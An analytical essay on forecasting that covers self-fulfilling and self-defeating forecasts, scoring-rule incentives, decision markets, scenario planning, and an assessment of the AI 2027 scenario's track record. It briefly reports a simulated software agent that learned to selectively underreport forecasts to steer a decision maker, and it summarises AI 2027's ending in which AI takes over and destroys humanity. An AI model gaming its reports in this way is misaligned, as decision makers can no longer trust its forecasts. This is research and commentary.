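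### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts his invented example of a bank run, in which depositors believe a false rumour that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and cause the bank to fail. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low.

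Despite both effects, a public forecast about society can be right if it is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to argue that such forecasts are possible. For a yes-or-no event, a graph can show how the event's probability after people react depends on the published forecast. At a forecast of 0 percent, that probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 percent it can't be higher. If the reaction has no sudden jumps, the curve must somewhere meet the line on which the two are equal.

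If the true probability jumps when the forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still accurate once published. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above 50 percent. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. Any forecast above 50 percent therefore makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 percent, so no forecast is accurate. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem in a less artificial setting, a model of an economy under uncertainty in which an accurate public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

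*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, proving that accurate prediction is always possible no matter how predictions influence events. Its standard of accuracy is statistical, meaning that outcomes simulated from the forecasts should be hard to tell from the real ones. In the distancing example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time and announce either 49 or 51 percent. Over many epidemics, cases would surge half the time, matching her average forecast. But anyone who knew the government's rule could work out from each announcement whether cases would surge. Accuracy on average is not much help with an event that happens once, such as the first year of explosive growth.

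### Why an accurate forecast may not score best

Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster who wants a good Brier score may prefer another number. If she reports *f* and the resulting probability is *q*, her expected score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Normally she can't change *q*, so her best strategy is to report honestly. If her report can change *q*, she can also reduce the second term, which measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when *q* is 0.5. She therefore has a reason to push *q* towards 0 or 1, whichever is easier.

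The table shows two simple reactions. In the first, people partly counteract the forecast, so *q* = 0.9 − 0.5*f*. In the second, they partly go along with it, so *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*f*.

| Reaction | She reports | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counteract the forecast | 50% | 65% | 0.2500 |
| | 57.5% | 61.25% | 0.2388 |
| | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |
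| | 70% | 55% | 0.2700 |
| People go along with the forecast | 0% | 10% | 0.1000 |
| | 25% | 30% | 0.2125 |
| | 50% | 50% | 0.2500 |
| | 100% | 90% | 0.1000 |

When people counteract the forecast, the fixed point is 60 percent, but reporting 57.5 percent scores slightly better. The lower report moves the event's probability a little further from 50 percent, which improves the forecaster's expected score by more than being 3.75 points off reduces it. When people go along with the forecast, the fixed point is 50 percent, which is the worst report she could make. Reporting 0 or 100 percent moves the probability to 10 or 90 percent, so she is only ten points off. Those two reports score equally well, even if one of them makes a catastrophe likely. The logarithmic score discourages false certainty, but not enough, since her best reports under it are still about 4 and 96 percent, which push the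 probability to 13 or 87 percent.

If the true probability changes linearly with the forecaster's report, the report with the best expected Brier score differs from the true probability by the strength of her influence times the report's distance from 50 percent, as long as that report lies between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the honest answer to the growth question is 20 percent, and each extra point in her forecast raises the true probability by a tenth of a point. Her best report is then about 16 percent. If each extra point raises it by only a fiftieth of a point, her best report is 19.4 percent. One user among thousands on a forecasting site therefore has almost no reason to misreport, but the writer of a forecast that moves markets might.

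*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a bank run in which a newspaper's forecast could be accurate at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under that formula, a forecast of 100 percent gets the best Brier score but makes a run about 95 percent likely, whereas a forecast of 10 percent would have made it only 10 percent likely.

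Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, some reactions to a forecast make the only fixed point, the one forecast that would be accurate once published, score worse in expectation than an inaccurate forecast. If reactions vary reasonably smoothly with the forecast, a report strictly between the extremes is almost never both accurate and best. They also simulated 948 reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the result of putting seven percentage points too many on one outcome and seven too few on another. This average is a poor guide to how large the errors would be in practice, because the simulated reactions were all straight lines drawn at random.

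For yes-or-no questions, if the organisers know an upper limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event, they can choose a scoring rule under which the expert's best report is as close to accurate as they like. But the stakes then become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and prove that every rule that achieves the same closeness has this defect. If there are several fixed points, the rule also gives the expert a reason to prefer either the highest or the lowest, even if a different one would be better for the world.

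With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error it can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence on the outcome. The LEAP question about slow, moderate or rapid AI progress has three outcomes. Splitting it into three yes-or-no questions wouldn't help if the same person answered them all, because the sum of her scores would itself be a scoring rule for three outcomes.

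### Asking what happens under each response

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen under each action the government might take. This works because a forecast of a surge in cases affects the number of cases only through what the government does. In the distancing example, the forecaster reports a 100 percent chance of a surge without distancing and 0 percent with it. Both numbers are still right after the government reads them and imposes distancing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures for several levels of emissions.

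Forecasting the outcome conditional on the response works under two conditions. The forecast must influence the outcome only through the response named in the question, and the response and the outcome must not share a hidden cause, which is the confounding that made a pause look dangerous. If both hold, the probability of the outcome given the response is the same whatever the forecaster says. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If we know only which variables can affect which, only conditions of this kind guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

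A forecast of explosive growth would be hard to separate from its own effects using conditional questions. It could lead governments to regulate, investors to buy chips and students to become AI researchers. A question conditional only on regulation would not account for changes in investment or recruitment. If the forecaster considered three levels of each response, she would have to make 27 forecasts, and 26 would be void because only one combination can occur.

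Conditional questions also let a forecaster cheat in a new way, by influencing which of her answers gets scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. A decision maker will take whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The forecaster knows that the first has a 50 percent chance and the second 25 percent. If she reports both honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead reports 20 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second, he takes the second, which halves his chance of success but improves her expected score to 0.19. Her false forecast is never scored, because he never takes the first action.

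Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, apart from useless ones such as a flat fee. For some reactions, the adviser does best by misreporting even the forecast that gets scored. They offer two solutions, both of which need more information than an ordinary scoring rule uses.

One solution is to reward the adviser mainly for results. Suppose success is worth one unit to the decision maker, and he gives her a score equal to what he gains plus a bonus of 0.2 times one minus her Brier score. If she is honest, her expected score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If she steers him to the second action, it is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41. The bonus rewards an accurate forecast for the action he takes, but is too small to make a worse action attractive. To make the bonus small enough, he has to know a minimum gap between the expected results of any two actions.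 She still has no incentive to be exact about the action he rejects.

Without a known gap, he can ask for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that payments can then strictly reward an adviser only for naming the best action and its expected value to the decision maker. Any reward for accuracy about other details would tempt her to recommend actions with predictable results. They propose selling shares in the project to her at rising prices. She buys until the next share costs more than she thinks it is worth, which reveals her estimate. If there are several advisers, none should be able to sell shares short, since they could then profit from the project's failure.

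This suits a company better than a government considering a pause in AI development. The government would have to assign a number to how well the world had turned out, perhaps decades later. The adviser would also face the problem of state-dependent value again, because her shares would pay out in a world that the decision had helped to shape.

The other solution is to remove the adviser's reward for making events predictable. The term *q*(1 − *q*) causes the trouble, so the organisers subtract an estimate of it and score only the squared error (*f* − *q*)². They can estimate this from repeated outcomes. If *n* cases follow the same forecast and the same response, and a share *s* of them turn out Yes, the estimate is

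(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

Say a forecaster gives each company that adopts a certain AI system a 30 percent chance of cutting staff within a year, and 40 out of 100 do. Her penalty is the squared gap between 30 and 40 percent, 0.0100, minus 0.0024 because the result might partly be luck, which leaves 0.0076. Boeken and colleagues show that this method gives the right incentive even with a small sample, but it needs at least two cases for each response. Tournament organisers could therefore use it for questions about many companies or hospitals, but not for the growth question, which concerns a single world economy and will resolve only once.

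### Choosing at random to keep advisers honest

Hanson's original decision markets, which cancel forecasts about any action not taken, have the weakness that Othman and Sandholm identified. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses an example where a company chooses between solar and wind power. The current market forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays each expert for how much she improves on the previous forecast.

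If she corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar, which she correctly believes is a poor investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

This kind of misreporting can also emerge without anyone planning it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulates a single software agent learning by trial and error how to report to a decision maker who always takes the top-ranked action. In most runs the agent learned to report much as it would under a randomised rule, but in some it learned to underreport selectively.

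Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market gives experts an incentive to forecast honestly only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The decision maker also has to divide each expert's score by the probability of the action it takes. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students who know which questions he is likely to pick will neglect the others. But if he might pick any question, and gives more weight to those he was less likely to pick, students do best to prepare for all of them equally.

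Suppose the company takes the favoured action 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time. When it takes the unlikely action, it multiplies the expert's score by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, her forecast for that action counts as much on average as if the company were certain to take it. Correcting her solar forecast now earns her an expected 2/9 of a point, or 0.22, even though the company will probably choose wind. If she also lies about wind, she loses an expected 0.32 points on that forecast, which leaves her at −0.10, so she now does better by being honest.

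The drawback is that the company must sometimes act against good advice. In this example, choosing solar one time in 20 lowers the overall chance of a profit by only about a third of a percentage point. The harm could be much greater for an AI developer choosing between releasing a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and delaying it, with a 1 percent risk. A one-in-20 chance of releasing it anyway would add 0.45 percentage points to the risk. A one-in-1,000 chance would add only 0.009 points, but the developer would then have to multiply scores for the release forecast by 1,000.

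According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. That trust is hard to establish when an action is dangerous. Few forecasters would believe that a government would release a system it considered dangerous because a lottery selected that option.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting something observable instead, which indicates each action's consequences and can be scored whatever the decision maker does. For example, a developer could ask advisers to predict the result of an outside laboratory's safety test, run the test whether or not it releases the system, and then decide without a lottery. Advisers would have no reason to misstate their forecasts to affect which one gets scored. How much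 this helps the decision depends on how well the test measures the danger.

### Sealed forecasts and competing forecasters

If a forecast affects the outcome because people read it, the organisers can keep it secret. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, on AI forecasters that predict worlds they can't influence. In one version, the organisers draw lots after the forecaster submits her answer. With a one-in-ten chance, they seal the forecast until the question resolves and then score it. Otherwise they publish it and never score it. Since only a sealed forecast can earn points, her best report is the probability of the event given that her forecast stays sealed.

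This is honest, but it answers a different question, which is how likely the event would be if nobody saw her forecast. Suppose that probability is 70 percent, and that people who see a forecast counteract it as in the table. When she reports 70 percent and the organisers publish it, the true probability falls to 55 percent. Her forecast may still be what readers need from a warning, because it is the probability they face if they don't respond, but it is 15 points too high for someone planning around the event.

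Sealing also has drawbacks. One warning in ten never reaches the people who could act on it, and the forecaster builds a track record at a tenth of the usual speed. On a popular question, hundreds of other forecasts would still be public, and they would influence the outcome even if one forecaster's answer were sealed.

Competition can remove the motive to misreport without hiding anything. Suppose two forecasters answer the same question, and each earns the other's Brier score minus her own. The part of the score that comes from the event's unpredictability is the same for both, so it cancels, and neither gains by making the event more predictable. Take the reaction in which people go along with the forecast, and assume they respond to the average of the two reports. If one forecaster honestly reports 50 percent and the other exaggerates and reports 100 percent, the true probability becomes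 70 percent. The honest forecaster is off by 20 points and the other by 30, so the one who exaggerated loses.

This protection fails if one forecaster is too influential. If people ignored the honest rival, the report of 100 percent would make the event 90 percent likely, so the exaggerator would be off by 10 percentage points and the rival by 40. In this example, the exaggerator has a smaller error than the rival once people give the exaggerator's forecast more than five-eighths of the weight. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a related result for prediction markets, where equilibrium prices are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

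Boeken and colleagues mention work by Hudson that applies this kind of zero-sum competition to forecasts used for decisions. If two advisers hold the same beliefs, neither gains by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action. The energy expert was also competing, but against the market's previous forecast, and she profited by steering the company towards the action on which that forecast was wrong. Competition therefore works best between forecasters who know about the same things.

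Forecasters can also reach a fixed point by revising repeatedly, each time reporting the probability they see given the reaction to their last report. When people counteract the forecast as in the table, a first report of 90 percent leads to revisions of 45, 67.5, 56 and 62 percent, which converge on 60. If there are several fixed points, the first forecast can determine which one they reach. In the bank-run formula, a first forecast of 55 percent would fall to 10 percent, while one of 65 percent would rise to 90. Both newspapers could end up with perfectly accurate forecasts, even though the bank would probably survive in one case and suffer a run in the other.

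### Have AI forecasts changed AI?

The best-known precedent is Moore's law, which began as an observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. As Sarma and colleagues recount, it later became a target. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms, investors and governments could plan around the same pace. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace.

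Moore was well placed to judge, but we can't infer from his remark how fast chips would have improved without a shared target. If the industry would have followed a slower schedule just as closely, there were several fixed points, and the law's long record of accuracy owes as much to coordination as to foresight. If physics and competition would have produced the same pace anyway, the forecast changed little.

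Sarma and colleagues don't estimate how much funding and talent forecasts about AI attract. The effect is hard to isolate because an impressive new model can raise both forecasts and investment. The effect also complicates their own assessment of the evidence, because they rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about AI timelines, since it shows that the industry expects progress soon. To the extent that forecasts attracted that capital, it shouldn't count as independent support for them. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar problem when they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

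Warnings about AI are often meant to prevent what they predict. A vivid account of disaster, such as the AI 2027 scenario, might persuade governments to slow development, which would lower the risk. It might instead persuade companies and rival governments that they are in a race, which could raise the risk, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. Growing attention to AI risk led three participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to lower their forecasts, but the study didn't test whether forecasts had produced that attention.

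A successful warning also looks like a false alarm. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 60 percent chance, developers respond with safeguards that cut the chance to 10 percent, and the disaster doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.36, while a colleague who said 10 percent from the start gets 0.01. If she had given two forecasts, 60 percent without the safeguards and 10 percent with them, the second would have scored 0.01 too, and readers would know why she was worried. The first still couldn't be scored, because the safeguards were adopted.

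To show that a forecast has influence, researchers need to estimate how much the outcome would have changed if the published probability had been different. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes this point about election markets, where showing that a price moved and that people talked about it isn't enough. The paper cites earlier research which found that the effects of public forecasts are mixed and often overstated, and that donors, politicians and journalists respond more strongly than ordinary voters.

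Nechepurenko's own examples show how hard it is to measure whether a forecast influenced behaviour. On the prediction market Polymarket, the price of a bet on Donald Trump winning the 2024 presidential election rose by 11 cents after the June debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price again rose by 11 cents and stayed there. Nechepurenko rates the second rise as much more likely to have influenced behaviour. But he calculates this rating from trading patterns, not from measured changes in donations or news coverage, and the assassination attempt could have changed both even if the market hadn't existed.

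Researchers could get better evidence of whether AI forecasts influence events by varying the forecast while the news stays the same. A forecasting platform could publish its AGI estimate at randomly chosen times and check whether investment or policy statements change afterward. Corrections are a natural experiment of this kind. When the LEAP team changed its description of the 23 percent figure for rapid progress, AI itself hadn't changed, so any difference in how readers responded before and after would be evidence of influence. But one correction to a white paper is unlikely to have a measurable effect.

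A direct experiment would be more sensitive. Researchers could show 200 investors a forecast of AGI by 2030 and another 200 a forecast of AGI by 2040, both genuine, then ask each investor what share of a fund they would put into AI companies. If the answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of 2 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. It would measure only what investors say they would do. To estimate the effect on when AGI arrives, researchers would also need to know how closely those answers match real investments and how much sooner AGI would arrive for each extra billion dollars invested.

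## Does writing scenarios improve forecasts or distort them?

The investors in that experiment would see only a date. A scenario also describes the events that might lead up to that date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. A story like this can make readers consider a future they had ignored, but it can also make that future seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

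### Planning for several futures

Herman Kahn used scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Around 1970 Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted them for business. They described futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply, so Shell's managers had already considered what to do before the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. This is the method's most famous success, but it is a single case, and people retell it because it turned out well.

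A finance ministry that relies on payroll taxes could use the same method to plan for AI. Its planners would start from the decision of how to raise revenue over the next 15 years, and set aside whatever is already settled, such as the number of people who will reach retirement age. They would then pick the two most important uncertainties, perhaps whether AI's abilities keep growing and whether employers adopt AI quickly. Two possible answers to each give four futures. For each future, the planners would name an early sign that the world was heading towards it.

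| Future | Payroll tax revenue | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities level off, slow adoption | Grows as before | New models barely improve on old ones |
| Abilities level off, fast adoption | Dips, then steadies | Job losses in a few office occupations only |
| Abilities keep growing, slow adoption | Holds up for years, then may drop suddenly | A widening gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for |
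| Abilities keep growing, fast adoption | Falls steeply while profits rise | Wages shrink as a share of national income |

The planners then test each plan against all four futures. Keeping the present taxes works well in the first future but fails in the last. The ministry could instead prepare the laws and computer systems it would need to tax profits or consumption more heavily, without raising those taxes yet. That costs a little in every future and helps most in the last. Planners can compare plans this way without assigning a probability to any future.

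### The case for each method when the past is a poor guide

Unlike a probability forecast, which succeeds if it is accurate, a set of scenarios can succeed even if none of them comes true, as long as it leads to a plan that copes with what does happen. This matters most after a regime change. If one economist gives the last future a 2 percent chance, another gives it 20 percent, and no past frequency can settle who is right, the ministry can still look for a plan it would not regret in either case. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners work this way, preparing for an attack or an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is.

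Forecasting tournaments also offer little reassurance about rare events. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the question writers in the IARPA tournaments chose events that experts gave a 10 to 90 percent chance. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether the same methods could produce teams able to handle rare, extreme events, and they expected the methods' benefit to shrink towards zero as events got rarer.

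Their illustration uses rough estimates of forecasters' skill. To catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters raise a false alarm in 16 percent of the cases where the event doesn't happen, and ordinary forecasters do so in 31 percent. A superforecaster's alarm is right about 75 percent of the time if the event has a 50 percent chance, but only about 3 percent of the time if the event has a 1 percent chance and the forecaster's skill stays the same.

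Tetlock and colleagues were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way of judging extreme risks. They argue that planners can't avoid probabilities, because preparing for every danger is too expensive. Without a way to rank dangers, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a new technology.

The ministry has the same problem. Suppose its preparations cost 1 billion dollars and would save 20 billion in the last future and nothing in the others. They are worth the money if that future is more than 5 percent likely. A ministry that goes ahead has in effect decided that it is, even if nobody wrote the number down. The economists' disagreement matters because their estimates, 2 and 20 percent, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If they had said 6 and 20 percent, the ministry could have ignored the difference.

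### How imagining a future changes its probability

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true in full, but often makes it sound more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by that suspension. The longer story can't be more likely, because it is only one way the suspension could happen. But its average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension that they had not thought of.

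Tetlock ran a longer test with experts, described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He first asked them about broad possible futures for Canada and Japan, such as whether Canada would hold together. They then considered more detailed versions of each future and imagined how each could come about. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures rose until they added up to more than 1, although such probabilities can't exceed 1 in total. Dividing each probability by the total corrects the sum, but the individual probabilities may still be wrong because people may have inflated the futures that were easier to imagine by more than the others.

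The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas and are usually the better forecasters, were the most prone to this. They took each story seriously and gave too much probability to too many of them. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, resisted it better because they dismissed stories that didn't fit that idea.

Canada held together, so imagining its break-up was bound to look like a distraction. In a period of rapid change, forecasters might make the opposite mistake and give too little probability to anything new. Paul Schoemaker defended scenarios on similar grounds. In experiments he published in 1993, students who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so Schoemaker argued that planners could use the bias towards vivid stories to counteract overconfidence.

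In three field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had professionals judge long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. Overall, the professionals' confidence didn't consistently rise or fall. They judged an investment more favorably after a scenario in which it was useful, and less favorably after one in which it wasn't. Those who worked with several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

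Scenario planners hope for this preference for flexibility, but the same experiments suggest that whoever picks the scenarios strongly influences the decision. An adviser who shows the finance ministry only the last row of the table will probably get the preparations approved, and one who shows it only the first row probably won't. There is also some evidence that scenarios reduce other biases. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment in which scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. All these trials measured what people thought and chose, which is easier than finding out whether a 20-year investment turned out well.

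### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Critics of AI 2027 have argued for this reason that its later events are extremely unlikely, since many different things all have to go as described.

The calculation is right but easy to misuse. The 90 percent has to be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones happened. People often estimate each step by itself, even though steps may share a cause. Suppose AI research is easy in half of possible futures, where each step has a 99 percent chance, and hard in the other half, where each has an 81 percent chance. Each step has a 90 percent chance on average, but all ten happen in 51 percent of futures.

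Readers may also care only about the ending. Scenario writers often reply that their story illustrates a class of futures, which can be likely even if every story in it is unlikely. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 90 percent chance of happening, and a failed step has an even chance of being replaced by something else that leads to the same ending. Each step or its replacement then happens 95 percent of the time, and the ending has a 60 percent chance. If the ending depends on only three of the ten steps, its chance is 73 percent even without replacements.

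That reply is fair only if the writers say what belongs to the class. A forecaster can put a probability on "AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2028" but can't do much with "something like this story". Sceptics can also misuse the arithmetic, since almost any event will look improbable if it is split into enough uncertain steps.

### Attaching questions to scenarios

In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write several distinct scenarios. They then work backwards from each one to events that would show fairly soon that the world was heading there, and turn these events into a cluster of short-term forecasting questions. The forecasts help them judge which scenario is becoming more likely. A cluster can also make up for the weakness of single questions, which told forecasters little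 by themselves even when researchers had selected them for informativeness.

How much evidence a cluster of questions adds depends on whether the questions are separate. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast scenario a 20 percent chance and a slow one 80 percent. Each of five events is 60 percent likely in the fast scenario and 30 percent likely in the slow one. If all five happen, and they are independent within each scenario, her probability for the fast one should rise to 89 percent. But if all five measure the same thing, such as spending on chips, and always happen together, they count as one event and her probability should rise to only 33 percent.

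Sarma and colleagues give US policymakers similar advice. They recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as dates to plan around. Agencies would choose AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, including some with short timelines, and add them to their existing contingency planning. They would also decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider. For example, they would revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems completed multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automated more than half of AI research. Workforce policy could instead respond to observed job losses, while investment in innovation would continue whatever anyone believed about timelines.

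Outsiders can test whether an AI system finishes a multi-week project, but it is much harder for them to observe what share of AI research is automated. The companies doing the research hold the data and, as Sarma and colleagues recognise, may not want to share it. Sarma and colleagues also largely assume that investment and progress continue. They do not develop a scenario in which AI stagnates, which a planner in Shell's tradition would probably have included.

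AI forecasters may make much bigger sets of scenarios practical. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ten yes-or-no variables produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, which would be crazy to ask of people but takes an AI system only a little more computing. These systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters on those questions. Both people and AI systems have made forecasts about AI itself that were too low. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI has since solved one.

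### AI 2027 as a forecast

Alexander also co-wrote the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival races to catch up. By March 2027 these systems outperform its human programmers, and by the end of the year AI is superintelligent. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and another in which they race on and the AI destroys humanity. Lifland, one of the five writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted a scenario that ran from start to finish, because people who warned of an AI takeover were not working out what it would look like.

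Unlike Shell, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy, and they follow a single path for most of the story. The two endings start from roughly the same premises, so almost nothing that happens before they divide can help a reader decide between them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and did it again. If writers choose the most likely next event at every stage, the story can easily end up too fast. Suppose each of ten independent steps has an 80 percent chance of taking two months and a 20 percent chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the more likely length will finish in 20 months, but there is an 89 percent chance that at least one step takes a year, and the median total is 40 months. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI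 when they published and that their medians had been somewhat later, so a reader who knew only the title would have misunderstood what they believed.

Metaculus forecasters can answer a series of questions based on the AI 2027 scenario, whose authors advised on the questions. The series covers AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The questions resemble the clusters that Scoblic and Tetlock proposed, except that they all belong to one scenario. If the answers start to go against AI 2027, forecasters will know that the scenario is off track, but not which other future has become more likely.

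### How its dated predictions have fared

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the others to be on schedule. The table combines some of those results with the group's next review, in August.

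| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI assistants that can use a computer appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find wide use | Correct |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
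| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, possibly more |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders by mid-2026 | Probably not |

AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain on SWE-bench. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that helps to track the worldview behind AI 2027. Its respondents expected a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 percent. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

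The 65 percent figure depends on how the results are combined. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. To its credit, AI Futures Project preferred the lowest figure, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it thought those should count for less. Some of the scenario's successes were easy, though, and the group says that one long passage about how developers train AI to behave was already true when the scenario was published.

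In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the worst misses, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up. The biggest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and they now wonder whether they should have picked a different one.

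An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, also checks the record. It lists the evidence for and against each prediction and gives it one of six statuses, including "Not Yet Testable". AI agents collect the evidence and a person approves each change of status. FutureSearch's assessment is useful because its forecasters had disagreed beforehand. They studied the timeline models behind AI 2027 and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later they found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

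Kokotajlo's supporters also cite *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog, describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. That is impressive, but Alexander is Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember an old scenario if it did well.

### Why its authors keep changing their dates

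Kokotajlo moved his forecasts later during 2025, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026. By April he had reversed much of that change.

| When in 2026 | Kokotajlo's forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Full coding automation by late 2029 (median) | |
| April | Mid-2028 (median) | Faster progress on long coding tasks |
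| August | November 2027 (median) | New estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |
| November | AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers, a harder test, likely during 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

New data explain only part of the April change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for full coding automation. He had assumed it would need AI able to complete three-year tasks 80 percent of the time, and he cut the task length to one year because a new model had impressed him. The change was reasonable if the old requirement was a guess, but it shows how much the forecast date depends on judgement.

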